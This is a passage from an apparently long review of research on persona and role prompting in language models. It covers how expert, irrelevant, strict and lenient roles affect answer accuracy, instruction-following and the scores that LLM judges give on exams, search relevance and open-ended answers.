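where $M$ is the share of correct answers and $\varnothing$ means no persona. An expert's advantage should be zero or more. For irrelevant personas, such as "Your name is Gustavo" or "Your favorite color is green", it should be exactly zero, and the team takes the worst result among twelve names or six colours. A third measure, fidelity, is a rank correlation that shows whether accuracy rises with the persona's education, its specialisation or how well its field matches the task.

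A plain label such as "expert in biology" made no significant difference on 55% to 92% of the tasks, depending on the model. It helped on 7% to 33% of them and hurt on up to 11%. Narrower experts, which another model generated for each question, did somewhat better. With the middle level of specialisation, Llama-3.1-70B improved on 37% of tasks and got worse on none. Part of the gain may come from a hint, because a label such as "expert in properties of the ceiling function" also identifies the mathematics the question needs. The average effects were small, at 0.8 percentage points for each extra level of specialisation and 0.2 for each step towards the right field.

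Irrelevant personas lowered accuracy more than expert personas raised it. Names or colours significantly lowered accuracy on 14% to 59% of tasks, by almost 30 points in the worst cases. Taking the worst of twelve names exaggerates the effect, since one of them will look bad by chance, but a regression across all the results also showed significant average losses. Larger models were no more robust. Telling the models that irrelevant attributes should not affect their answers helped only the two largest and made the smaller ones worse.

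### Losses in recall and gains in style

Many people use roles for writing and advice, where accuracy is only part of what matters. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) argue in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* that personas have opposite effects on this kind of work and on work that depends mainly on accuracy. They tested six fairly small open models with twelve personas. Eight were specialists, such as a mathematician or a software engineer, and four were general characters, such as a critic or a safety monitor. They tested each persona at three lengths, roughly 5, 75 and 150 tokens (words or pieces of words).

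In the main comparison, accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% with no persona to 68.0% with the shortest personas and 66.3% with the longest. The researchers suggest that a persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode, which interferes with recalling facts from its original training. If so, a longer persona would interfere more.

The detailed results don't fit that explanation well. With matched personas, Qwen2.5-7B scored the same as without them in science (68.3%) and the humanities (63.6%). Its losses came from the social sciences, where it fell from 82.7% to 78.1%, and from a miscellaneous category. The team had no specialist persona for either, so it used a description of a helpful assistant. Llama-3.1-8B did score lower in science, falling from 58.9% to 45.1%, and in the social sciences it fell from 77.3% to 21.8%. A model that had only lost access to its knowledge would score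 about 25% by guessing, so the long prompt probably disrupted the choice between the letters A to D in some other way.

For open-ended answers, the team used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn exchanges in eight categories, and had a model score each answer from 1 to 10. They report that long expert personas raised scores by 0.65 points in extraction (pulling information out of a text), 0.60 in STEM and 0.40 in reasoning, but lowered them by 0.65 in coding, 0.20 in the humanities and 0.10 in maths. These figures are shaky because each category has only ten questions. In the full results for Qwen2.5-7B, the gains in STEM and reasoning are the same, but the gain in extraction is only 0.20. Mistral-7B's average fell from 8.74 to 7.16 with matched expert personas.

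Hu and colleagues propose a system called PRISM that applies a persona only where it helps. The model writes questions suited to each persona, answers them with and without it, and compares the two answers in both orders. If the persona's answer wins both times, it is used to train a small add-on to the model's weights, which learns to imitate such answers without the persona in the prompt. A switch learns to predict from the question whether the add-on will help. In Qwen2.5-7B, the switch activated the add-on for about 6% of MMLU questions and 73% to 78% of safety-test prompts. The model's MMLU score stayed at 71.7%, and its MT-Bench average rose from 7.56 to 7.76. The gain is modest, and the method relies on the model to judge its own answers fairly.

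*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off within single answers. GPT-4o mini answered 1,140 open questions in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology, and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers from 1 to 5 without being shown which prompt had produced them. One condition used a short generic role such as "You are an experienced cardiologist". In another, a search program and a second model picked the most suitable of 38 longer role prompts.

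| Prompt | Accuracy | Depth | Clarity | Average of six scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.05 | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.39 |
| Generic expert | 4.05 | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.37 |
| Selected expert | 4.01 | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.38 |

With role prompts, answers gained depth but lost clarity, and accuracy was flat or slightly lower. The average score hides nearly all of these changes. Xiao and colleagues designed the longer role prompts to encourage professional terminology, so some loss of clarity was to be expected, but the generic role moved the scores in the same direction. The selected expert roles scored slightly higher than no role on requests for advice (4.40 against 4.38) and lower on requests for explanations (4.32 against 4.44).

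Adding a role reduced performance most in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which compared requests from real chat logs with and without the role that users had assigned the model. Both versions carried the same added constraints, such as avoiding commas, writing exactly eight sentences or ending with a set phrase, and a program checked whether the responses met them. In all eight models, the share of prompts with every constraint satisfied was lower when the role was present. The smallest drop was from 74.9% to 58.0%, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the largest was from 89.0% to 58.9%, for Llama-3.3-70B.

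These drops are large for a phrase as short as "as a data scientist". Longer answers don't explain them, since the effect hardly changed when the team adjusted for length. Compliance fell most for constraints on the body of the text, such as forbidden words and word counts, and less for titles and section labels. The team interprets this as the tendency to elaborate like an expert interfering with following the constraints.

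### Why the results differ

Findings on expert roles differ partly because studies measure different things. A role can do little to improve scores on tests of recall, because it doesn't supply facts the model lacks. When a grader scores an essay or an email, tone and structure also count, and a role can easily change those.

Scores depend on format even on tests with an answer key. Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, report that adding an expert role to a step-by-step prompt raised scores by up to 44 percentage points. The largest gain was on AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra questions with five options, where Gemma3-12B scored 23% with a plain step-by-step prompt and 67% with the role added.

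But 23% is close to guessing, and the same model solved 85% of the school maths problems in another benchmark, GSM8K, without a role, so it could probably already do algebra. The higher score more likely came from the marking. A program took the earliest suitable letter in the reply as the answer, so a reply that discussed option A before settling on D could be marked wrong. If the role made replies tidier, the score would rise with no improvement in the algebra. Other results from Khan and colleagues also look erratic. GPT-4o gained about nine points on AQuA-RAT and nothing on GSM8K, and Phi4-14B fell from 64.6% to 40.0% on a test of common sense.

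For open-ended answers, the measured effect of a role prompt depends on which model grades them. Ji and colleagues had four models grade the same 200 pairs of answers against the same checklists. The table gives the change in score, on a scale from 1 to 5, when the answer came from a prompt with a role.

| Grader | Expert depth | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | +0.35 | +0.08 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +0.37 | +0.02 |
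| GPT-5.4 | +0.28 | −0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.05 | −0.15 |

All four graders gave higher depth scores to answers written with the role, though the increase from Claude Opus was very small. Correctness scores rose with some graders and fell with others, so a researcher using only the Qwen grader could have concluded that roles make answers more accurate, and one using only Claude Opus that they make answers less accurate.

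Part of the gain in depth also seems to come from length, since among Qwen answers of similar length the gain was 0.46 points instead of 0.97. Human annotators who scored 100 pairs without knowing which answer had the role largely agreed with the main grader about depth, so that gain is probably real. It is unclear whether the preference that Xu and colleagues measured in 2023 is real, because they used a single grader and didn't control for length.

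### From answering to judging

Judging an answer is a different task from producing one. A judge may detect a contradiction in a proof that it could not have written. It may also accept a fluent wrong answer to a question that it would have answered correctly. How much a judge needs to recall depends on the prompt. If the prompt includes the correct answer to a chemistry question, the judge mostly has to compare two texts, so it doesn't matter whether a role helps it remember chemistry. Without a reference answer, the judge has to know the chemistry or work it out.

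The multiple-choice experiments are the closest to this second case, because the model picks from answers that someone else wrote. The MMLU test by Hu and colleagues is especially close, since their models wrote nothing and the team compared the probabilities of the four answer letters. Telling a judge "You are an expert chemist" probably won't make it catch many factual errors that it would otherwise miss, but this is an inference, and direct tests of judges under personas are better evidence. The limit is clearer in the example of the guard in the dungeon. Whether the killing is the stronger move depends on what the key opens, and calling the judge an expert player doesn't give it that information.

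The harm from irrelevant names and colours is also a good reason to test any role before using it, even one that looks harmless. A role from the wrong field could lead a judge to refuse items, as happened with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The fall in instruction-following is more worrying for judges, because written criteria are instructions. A verdict in a fixed format at the end of a reply also resembles the set closing phrases that models with a role often failed to produce. But those models were writing long answers for users. A judge that returns one number has much less room to elaborate, so it would not necessarily lose 17 to 30 points.

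These experiments used multiple-choice questions, which have one right option and no pass mark. A model can't be strict or lenient in answering them, so the experiments can't show whether a role makes a judge stricter.

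## Strict and lenient roles in judge models

A strict role usually lowers a judge model's scores and a lenient role usually raises them, provided the task leaves the judge some discretion. There is much less evidence that either role helps the judge tell good work from bad.

### Pass-or-fail verdicts

Laddha and colleagues gave six roles to five small open models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters. The roles were a strict reviewer, a lenient teacher, an industry professional, a logic-focused evaluator, a safety auditor and a judge of helpfulness. In each role, a model judged 64,824 solutions to problems in mathematics, science and general reasoning, and could see the correct answer to each problem.

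The team tested two kinds of verdict. For a quick verdict, the judge had ten tokens to reply with one word, "Correct" or "Incorrect". For a reasoned verdict, it had up to 8,192 tokens to explain its reasoning before ruling. Reasoning did not always improve accuracy. Of the 13 judges that gave both kinds of verdict without a role, eight were more accurate on mathematics with quick verdicts, and eight were more accurate on general reasoning with reasoned verdicts.

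The table gives each judge's accuracy in per cent.

| Judge | Verdict | No role | Strict | Lenient | Other four roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Quick | 86.79 | 86.67 | 76.59 | 85.44–87.08 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Reasoned | 83.70 | 78.34 | 81.26 | 81.61–84.49 |
| Qwen3-4B | Quick | 87.56 | 89.02 | 89.71 | 88.35–89.74 |
| Qwen3-4B | Reasoned | 87.81 | 87.71 | 87.79 | 87.84–88.01 |
| Qwen3-14B | Quick | 89.51 | 89.38 | 89.40 | 89.32–89.37 |
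| Qwen3-14B | Reasoned | 87.93 | 87.75 | 88.01 | 87.80–88.24 |
| Phi-4 | Quick | 89.55 | 89.80 | 89.33 | 89.60–89.88 |
| Phi-4 | Reasoned | 87.17 | 87.26 | 85.90 | 86.03–87.12 |
| Phi-4-mini | Quick | 88.22 | 86.86 | 86.93 | 86.69–87.75 |
| Phi-4-mini | Reasoned | 87.61 | 75.70 | 86.51 | 83.62–87.44 |

The Lenient role lowered LLaMA-3.1-8B's score by 10.2 points on quick verdicts, and the Strict role lowered Phi-4-mini's score by 11.9 points when it reasoned. Most of the other changes were small. Qwen3-14B's score on quick verdicts varied by only 0.08 points across the six roles.

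Laddha and colleagues measure robustness by the range, which is accuracy under the best role minus accuracy under the worst. The range leaves out the baseline, so a judge that lost ten points under every role would have a range of zero and look perfectly robust. On quick verdicts, all six roles raised Qwen3-4B above its baseline, by 0.8 to 2.2 points, and all six lowered Phi-4-mini, by 0.5 to 1.5 points. Qwen3-14B also scored below its baseline under every role, but by less than 0.2 points, which is close to the sampling error. Strict and Lenient ask for opposite things, so their content is unlikely to explain why both made Qwen3-4B more accurate. The system message itself is a more likely cause, since every role had one and the baseline didn't. The team could have tested this with an irrelevant role, such as a gardener, but didn't include one.

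Laddha and colleagues say that, in the two largest losses, LLaMA under the Lenient role accepted wrong solutions that had plausible reasoning, and Phi-4-mini under the Strict role doubted correct ones. They give no counts, so readers can't tell from the paper how much of each loss came from a shift in the threshold and how much from lower sensitivity.

A rough calculation shows how large the shifts could be. Based on the two solving models' accuracy on each benchmark, about 68% of the solutions were correct and about 20,500 were wrong. The Lenient role caused LLaMA to make about 6,600 more mistaken verdicts. If all of them were false passes, LLaMA passed another 32% of the wrong solutions. If all of Phi-4-mini's additional mistakes were false fails, it rejected another 17% of the correct solutions.

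A judge's threshold for passing an answer can also shift without changing its accuracy. For the three best judges without a role, 60% to 65% of the errors on quick verdicts were false passes. If a strict role had removed 300 of Qwen3-14B's false passes and added 300 false fails, its accuracy would have stayed the same. Such a shift is especially easy to miss when the threshold is already near the point where accuracy peaks, because small moves in either direction then barely change accuracy.

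The role prompts also conflict with the ordinary judge prompt, which tells the model to look only at the final answer and ignore the reasoning steps. The Strict role tells it to penalise missing steps, and the Lenient role tells it to give partial credit, which a one-word verdict can't express. Laddha and colleagues suggest that the steady judges have learned a stable boundary between correct and incorrect. The experiment can't distinguish this from a simpler explanation, that those judges followed the judge prompt when it conflicted with the role, while LLaMA and Phi-4-mini sometimes followed the role.

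### Does reasoning give a role more influence?

Laddha and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes a judge easier to sway, because a role can influence every additional token the judge writes. Phi-4-mini fits this well, with its range growing from 1.06 points on quick verdicts to 11.74 on reasoned ones. Phi-4's range grew from 0.55 to 1.36, and Qwen3-14B's from 0.08 to 0.49. But LLaMA's range shrank from 10.49 points to 6.15, and Qwen3-4B's from 1.39 to 0.30. Growth in three judges out of five is weak support for a general rule. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the reasoned prompt is worded differently and the Qwen models sampled at a temperature of 0.6 when they reasoned.

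The effect of reasoning may depend on the role. Lenient lowered LLaMA's score by 10.2 points on quick verdicts but only 2.4 on reasoned ones, whereas Strict lowered it by 0.1 points on quick verdicts and 5.4 on reasoned ones. Phi-4-mini's large loss also came from Strict combined with reasoning. Perhaps a strict judge needs to find a fault before it fails an answer, and it finds one only if it goes through the steps. A lenient judge can pass the answer straight away, and writing out the comparison with the correct answer may make it less likely to pass a wrong one. This is speculation from two models, and Phi-4 doesn't fit, because Strict hardly affected it and Lenient did more harm when the model reasoned.

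### Marks on an exam

An exam marker can award partial credit, so a strict or lenient role has more scope to change the mark. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues had models mark the computer vision exams of 570 students. Two people had already marked each exam independently, and the study treated the average of their marks as correct. The exam was worth 35 points, and the two human markers differed by 2.61 points on average.

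The default role in this study was "a strict but fair teaching assistant", so the study compares two roles and has no role-free baseline. The strict version described a "HARSH" assistant who awards the minimum defensible score for flawed work and never gives partial credit for a task that doesn't run correctly. The team also wrote a lenient version. The table shows how far the average mark of five commercial models was above or below the human average.

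| Judge | Default | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.82 | −2.09 | +0.82 |
| GPT-5.5 | −1.65 | −4.25 | +1.13 |
| GPT-5.4 | −4.45 | −6.81 | +1.00 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −3.24 | −5.02 | not tested |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | −1.78 | −5.44 | +4.01 |

Every model's marks shifted in the direction of its role. The strict role lowered the average mark by 1.3 to 3.7 points, which is a lot for one short preamble, but human markers can differ by a similar amount. In one of the ten pairs of human markers, one person's marks averaged about three points higher than the other's on the same exams.

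The strict role affected open models far more. Under it, 14 of 17 had an average error of at least 8 points, while none of them did under the default role. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B gave almost every student zero. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave one student 0 out of 12 on a question that both human markers had given full marks, even though the credit listed in its own explanation added up to 10. Larger models did not reliably do better. GLM-4.5-Air, with 106 billion parameters, had an average error of 21 points.

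Most of the added error came from the two sentences about withholding credit, rather than the word "harsh". When the team kept those sentences but called the assistant "fair", Mistral's average error was still 25 points. With only the opening sentence about a harsh assistant, the average error of each of the three models tested stayed within two points of its default.

Habibullah and colleagues repeated the test on a machine learning exam that 1,038 students had taken, worth about 65 points. This time the strict role made ten of the 17 open models worse and seven better, because most models had marked this exam too generously under the default role. Qwen2.5-72B had been 10.3 points too high on average, and the strict role brought it to 1.7 points too low, cutting its average error from 10.6 to 5.4. The lenient role similarly helped GPT-5.4 on the first exam, where that model had been marking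 too low. In both cases the role happened to offset an existing bias, but a researcher with only one of these exams could easily have reported that a strict role, or a lenient one, makes a judge more accurate.

Gemini Flash-Lite graded the first exam both with and without reasoning. The strict role lowered its average mark by 3.7 points without reasoning and by 3.1 points with it. Reasoning cut the judge's average error under the default role from 3.3 points to 2.1, but it neither strengthened nor removed the effect of strictness. The test covers only one model, with one run per setting, but it is a cleaner comparison than the one between quick and reasoned verdicts because the prompt stayed the same.

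Training on human marks removed nearly all of the models' sensitivity to the role prompt. The team fine-tuned five small open models on about 3,900 answers that people had marked. None of the three demanding roles they tried (strict, rigorous and exacting) then raised the average error by more than 0.32 points on either exam. Before the training, the strict role had added almost 20 points to one of these models' error. The models had apparently learned from the examples what mark each answer should get, and the role prompt could no longer override this.

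### Reviews, essays and legal answers

Strict role prompts are appealing in peer review because language models tend to be generous reviewers. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) reports that a model rated 95.8% of the papers that people had rejected high enough to be accepted. The model gave most papers an 8. When told to be a tougher reviewer, it gave about 73% of papers a 6. Scores dropped a lot, but most papers still received the same rating, so the ratings didn't separate many of them.

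A role can also change strictness without mentioning it. *How Model Size, Temperature, and Prompt Style Affect LLM-Human Assessment Score Alignment* (2025) tested whether a judge given the role of an expert would agree better with human experts. The role produced higher scores than the standard prompt, though an expert might be expected to mark more strictly, and poorer agreement with the human ratings. The poorer agreement may reflect the higher scores rather than a worse ability to tell good work from bad.

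*Persona Matters* (2026) changed the judges' personas by steering the models' internal activations towards traits such as "evil" or "optimistic", without using prompts. Three models scored 4,500 simulated student answers. Evil judges marked more harshly, and good or optimistic ones more leniently. The shifts were about six times larger in gpt-oss-20b than in the Qwen models. They also depended on the subject. In Qwen3-4B, the gap between the harshest and kindest personas was 16 times wider for an essay on censorship than for a question about cell membranes. Steering is a more direct intervention than a role prompt, so role prompts may not produce effects of the same size. The difference between subjects is consistent with personas having the most influence where the right score is a matter of opinion.

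Models differ in strictness even when they share a prompt. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (Elganayni, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared a "lenient" judge, Qwen3-32B, with a "strict" one, DeepSeek-V3, on questions from Swiss law exams. Neither had been told to be lenient or strict, but DeepSeek-V3 scored the same four answering models 1.3 to 6.4 points lower on a scale from 0 to 100. Changing the judge model can therefore change the strictness by accident.

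The study's main interest is how each judge's feedback affected the models under evaluation. A program rewrote the answering models' instructions over six rounds, using the scores and comments of one judge. Elganayni and colleagues then had both judges score the resulting answers. Even when DeepSeek-V3 did the scoring, three of the four answering models did better with instructions developed under Qwen3-32B. The largest, Qwen3-235B, scored 68.7 with those instructions and 62.6 with the ones developed under DeepSeek-V3. The team suggests that strict comments produced narrow prohibitions tied to particular cases, while lenient ones produced general advice on structuring an answer. That is plausible, but the two judges differ in much more than strictness. Using one model in both a strict and a lenient role would have been a better test.

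### Harsher or more discerning?

The usual argument for giving a judge a strict role is that it will spread out scores that a generous judge would bunch near the top. Overton makes this argument in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, based on a small test at the University of Idaho. GPT-OSS-120B rated explanations that four models had written while labelling the sentiment of 400 texts. The prompt already asked for very critical evaluations, and Overton added three lines telling the judge to be a harsh but fair evaluator. The last line also told it to review its answer and change it if necessary. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average ratings fell by 0.15 to 0.25 points, depending on which model wrote the explanations. The scores also spread out more, which Overton took to mean that the judge was drawing sharper distinctions.

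A wider spread is useful only if it reflects real differences in quality, and the test had no human ratings to check that against. Overton had chosen Command A because it performed best on the sentiment task and Gemma 3 because it performed poorly, but the harsh judge hardly distinguished them more sharply than the original judge did. Averaged over the nine criteria, the original judge rated Command A 0.02 points above Gemma 3, and the harsh judge rated it 0.04 points above. However, a model can label sentiment badly and still explain itself well. The biggest change was in the coherence ratings of GPT-OSS's own explanations, which fell from 4.86 to 3.63, more than twice the drop for any other model. The test doesn't show whether those explanations were really less coherent than the rest.

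An older experiment did have human scores. Lu and Lin (2023), in *Characterised LLMs Affect its Evaluation of Summary and Translation*, gave a 13-billion-parameter model the roles of a teacher, a proofreader, a travel writer and an internet troll. Their experiment was for Eval4NLP 2023, a competition on using language models to evaluate text. They added the troll because the model scored too generously. The model rated each text from 1 to 10 on ten criteria, and a second program, trained on human scores, combined these ratings into one score. Because that program could correct for a uniformly harsh role, the results mostly reflect how well the model distinguished better texts from worse ones in each role.

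The teacher did best on summaries, with a rank correlation of 0.36 with the human scores, while the travel writer and the troll were slightly below zero. On translations from English to German, the travel writer led with 0.16, followed by the troll with 0.11, the teacher with 0.06 and the proofreader with 0.04. Lu and Lin concluded that strict standards and a critical attitude help. Their results don't fit this conclusion well, because the proofreader, whose prompt said it would give poor work a 1, came last on translations. They published no results for a judge without a role, so the teacher's lead on summaries doesn't show that having a role helped.

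The results of the exam study are clearer. The roles made the judges below harsher or more lenient but barely changed how they ranked the students. On the machine learning exam, the strict role moved Gemini Flash-Lite's marks from 6.0 points too high to 7.8 points too low, while its rank correlation with the human marks stayed at 0.88. On the computer vision exam, the strict role changed Flash-Lite's correlation from 0.84 to 0.83, and the lenient role left Gemini 3.1 Pro's at 0.94.

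The models distinguished less well between students when the strict role pushed most scores to the bottom of the scale. GLM-4-9B gave an average of 0.56 points out of 35, and its scores correlated at only 0.19 with human scores. GLM-4.5-Air gave 63% of the students zero but still distinguished among the rest, with a correlation of 0.53. Llama-3.1-8B gave every student the same score, so its scores could not be used to rank them.

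## The name of a role and the criteria written with it

Many role prompts combine a name with instructions, so if scores fall when a researcher adds one, the judge may have responded to the name, the instructions or both. In the exam study by Habibullah and colleagues, two sentences about withholding credit caused most of the damage done by a "strict" role, and the word "harsh" caused little. The Strict role that Laddha and colleagues used ends with "If uncertain, lower the score", which would probably lower scores even if the prompt never mentioned a reviewer.

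### Four versions of one prompt

Researchers can separate the effect of a role's name from the effect of its criteria by running the same prompt with neither, only the name, only the criteria, and both. The table gives made-up scores for killing the guard.

| | No written criteria | "Score only progress in the game" |
|---|---|---|
| No role | 5.0 | 7.8 |
| "You are a game master" | 5.4 | 8.0 |

Here the name adds 0.4 points without the criteria and 0.2 points with them, while the criteria add 2.8 points without the name and 2.6 with it. A researcher who compared only the prompt with neither (5.0) and the prompt with both (8.0) would report that a game-master role raises the score by three points. A reader might then copy the name and leave out the criteria, which produced most of the increase.

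The effect of a role's name can also depend on the criteria. An instruction to "apply the standards of your role" means little to a judge that has no role, so adding a name might change the judgments a great deal when the criteria include that instruction, but not otherwise. The name's effect could not then be summarized in a single number.

The criteria-only version should keep the same sentences in the same place, because length and position can also change scores. Some role names, such as "harsh reviewer", imply a standard themselves, while others, such as "chemist", don't. The test counts whatever the model infers from a name as part of the name's effect. A designer needs to know this combined effect when deciding whether to include the name.

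Published experiments on judges tend to cover only some of the four versions. Habibullah and colleagues, for instance, had no version without a role.

### A job title and a set of criteria

One study of search-engine evaluation tested the role line alone. To compare search engines, researchers collect queries, have assessors grade the relevance of the documents each engine returns, and score the engines from those grades. In *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation*, Mohtadi, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026) used language models as the assessors. They added one line, "You are acting as {persona}.", to the start of a standard judging prompt called UMBRELA, and used the prompt without that line as the baseline.

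Six models graded documents from two test collections. DL20 has 54 mostly short, factual queries, and RAG24 has 86 longer and more open ones. There were nine conditions, made up of the baseline and eight personas. Two of the personas stayed the same for every query:

- The search-quality rater is little more than a job title. Its description mentions "standard web search guidelines" but doesn't give any.
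- The evidence verifier has criteria. It should favour well-supported content and penalise speculative claims, even in a document on the right topic.

The other six varied with the query. From each of two collections, one of short character sketches and one of professional skill lists, a program chose one persona that suited the query, one that suited its general field, and one that suited neither. For a query about whether teachers should notify parents about state testing, the three sketches were a single parent campaigning for education reform, a sociology professor, and a designer of nightclub interiors.

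Mohtadi and colleagues measured agreement with human grades by quadratic-weighted kappa:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the share of documents that receive grade $i$ from the judge and grade $j$ from people, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each side uses each grade. Squaring the difference between grades makes a three-grade disagreement count nine times as much as a one-grade disagreement. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The table shows how much each of the two fixed personas changed the average kappa relative to the same model's baseline.

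| Judge | Rater, DL20 | Verifier, DL20 | Rater, RAG24 | Verifier, RAG24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.074 | −0.080 | −0.090 | −0.116 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.013 | +0.009 | +0.005 | +0.005 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | −0.051 | +0.016 | −0.011 | +0.008 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | −0.148 | −0.102 | −0.079 | −0.047 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −0.024 | +0.006 | −0.003 | −0.001 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.015 | +0.023 | −0.021 | −0.014 |

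Neither persona reliably increased the judges' agreement with the human assessors. The verifier did better than the rater in eight of the twelve comparisons, but most of the gaps are small, so this is only weak evidence that criteria matter more than a title. Lower agreement is also hard to interpret for the verifier, because the human assessors graded relevance. A judge that followed the verifier's criteria and marked down relevant but poorly supported documents would agree with them less.

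The other personas did no better. Across all eight, agreement with people rose in only 26 of the 96 combinations of persona, model and collection, and never by more than 0.039. The largest gain came from Qwen2.5-72B on DL20 with skill lists chosen to be irrelevant to the query, so expertise can't explain it.

GPT-4o agreed less with the human grades under every persona on both collections. On RAG24 its kappa fell by 0.072 to 0.116, and the irrelevant personas (−0.081 and −0.095) lowered it about as much as the ones that suited the query (−0.087 and −0.091). The drop seems to come mainly from having any persona at all. This is some evidence that a role line can change a judge's grades without adding any criteria.

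LLaMA-3.1-8B's agreement with people also fell under every persona. With the search-quality rater persona, it didn't improve on any of the 54 DL20 queries.

Changes in individual grades don't necessarily change which search engine comes out ahead. To check this, Mohtadi and colleagues ranked the engines by the judges' grades, ranked them again by the human grades, and compared the two rankings with Kendall's $\tau$:

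$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

$C$ is the number of pairs of engines in the same order in both rankings, and $D$ is the number in opposite orders. A $\tau$ of 0.9 means that 5% of the pairs are reversed. For GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and the two largest open models, $\tau$ was between 0.90 and 0.94 at baseline and between 0.86 and 0.96 with a persona. The personas mostly made these judges stricter or more lenient towards all the engines, so the order changed little. LLaMA-3.1-70B's rankings on RAG24 came closer to the human rankings under all eight personas, although its individual grades agreed better with human grades under only three.

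LLaMA-3.1-8B's rankings were less stable. On DL20 its $\tau$ fell from 0.90 to 0.63 with the evidence verifier, so the share of reversed pairs rose from about 5% to about 19%. The rater's title lowered $\tau$ less, to 0.72, even though it harmed the individual grades more. A small judge may be unable to apply extra criteria consistently, and inconsistent grades can favour some engines over others.

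A persona's effect on a particular engine also depended on the judge. On DL20, the effect went in the same direction with all six judge models for only 7 of 472 combinations of engine and persona. If a role helps an engine with one judge, researchers have little reason to expect it to help with another judge.

The judges read GPT-4o summaries of about 80 tokens to save money, and summaries that short may leave out the sources and evidence that the verifier was supposed to check. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026. Each persona had one wording and each judge ran at a temperature of zero, so the study doesn't show how many of the smaller changes are prompt noise. No version gave the verifier's criteria without "You are acting as", so the study also can't show what effect the criteria would have had alone.

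### Criteria without a role

In 2024, Murugadoss and colleagues tested the effect of criteria using prompts that gave the judge no role. Their eight datasets had human ratings on 34 qualities, such as fluency or completeness. The generic prompt asked only for a quality score. A second version named the specific quality without defining it, and a third added a definition and a description of what earns each score. The table shows the correlation between each judge's scores and the human ratings.

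| Judge | Generic | Quality named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

For GPT-4 Turbo, naming the quality produced almost all of the gain, and the rubric added 0.001. A name is apparently enough when the model already applies the word much as the human raters do. It works less well when the designer uses the word in an unusual sense. In one dataset of stories, where "logicality" meant how far a story obeys common sense, the average correlation rose from 0.193 with the generic prompt to 0.273 with the names and 0.340 with the rubrics. For harmlessness, it rose from 0.486 to 0.749 and then 0.928. The same probably applies to role names, so "game master" would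 be enough only if the model already associates the role with scoring moves by progress alone.

Since correlation ignores uniform shifts in strictness, the rubric could still have moved all of GPT-4 Turbo's scores.

Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a larger effect when they removed the criteria from a prompt that also had no role. GPT-4o's correlation with human scores fell from 0.666 to 0.591, and LLaMA-3.1-70B's from 0.641 to 0.555. Both drops were larger than those from removing the reference answer. The benchmark's criteria were detailed and written by hand, so removing them took away more information than removing a general fluency rubric would. Some of that detail was unnecessary, since describing only the scores 1 and 5 worked at least as well as describing all five. GPT-4o's repeated scores were just as consistent without the criteria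 (0.909 against 0.908, where 1 is perfect agreement), so a judge can seem reliable while measuring something other than what its designer wanted.

Criteria affect strictness in newer models too. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) withheld the official grading regulation from judges marking Thai bar exam essays. The average score given by GPT-5.4 Pro rose by 0.87 points, and agreement among three judges fell from 0.77 to 0.57. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiments, longer prompts raised agreement with people about toxicity from 0.910 to 0.941 but made no difference for sentiment, where agreement was already 0.96. Much of the gain for toxicity came from clearing up confusion about a scale that ran from −3 to 3.

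More explicit criteria don't always bring judges' ratings closer to people's. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 clarify the rubrics of three benchmarks without using any human ratings. Five judges then agreed more with one another but no more with people. The clarified rubrics presumably resolved some ambiguities differently than the human raters had.

Judges can also ignore criteria. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), researchers took 1,000 health conversations, kept each answer the same and reversed the criterion for judging it. A judge that followed the criterion should have reversed its verdict every time. The verdict reversed for 16.8% of the pairs with answers from Gemma and 32.2% of those with answers from LLaMA. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria, and some may not have been true opposites, although the researchers reviewed them by hand.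 Even so, the result suggests that in the guard example, a judge told to ignore real-world morality may still take points off for the killing. The designer has to check its scores to find out.

### Panels of judges in different roles

Some designers use several roles at once, hoping that a critic, a scientist and a member of the public will notice different things. *ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known evidence for this. Its judges read two answers to an open-ended question, discussed them over two rounds and voted. Each panel consisted of copies of one model. The researchers compared the panels' verdicts on 80 questions with the majority view of three people.

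| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, alone | 53.8% |
| ChatGPT, two agents with the same role | 53.8% |
| ChatGPT, two agents with different roles | 60.0% |
| GPT-4, alone | 61.3% |
| GPT-4, two agents with different roles | 63.8% |

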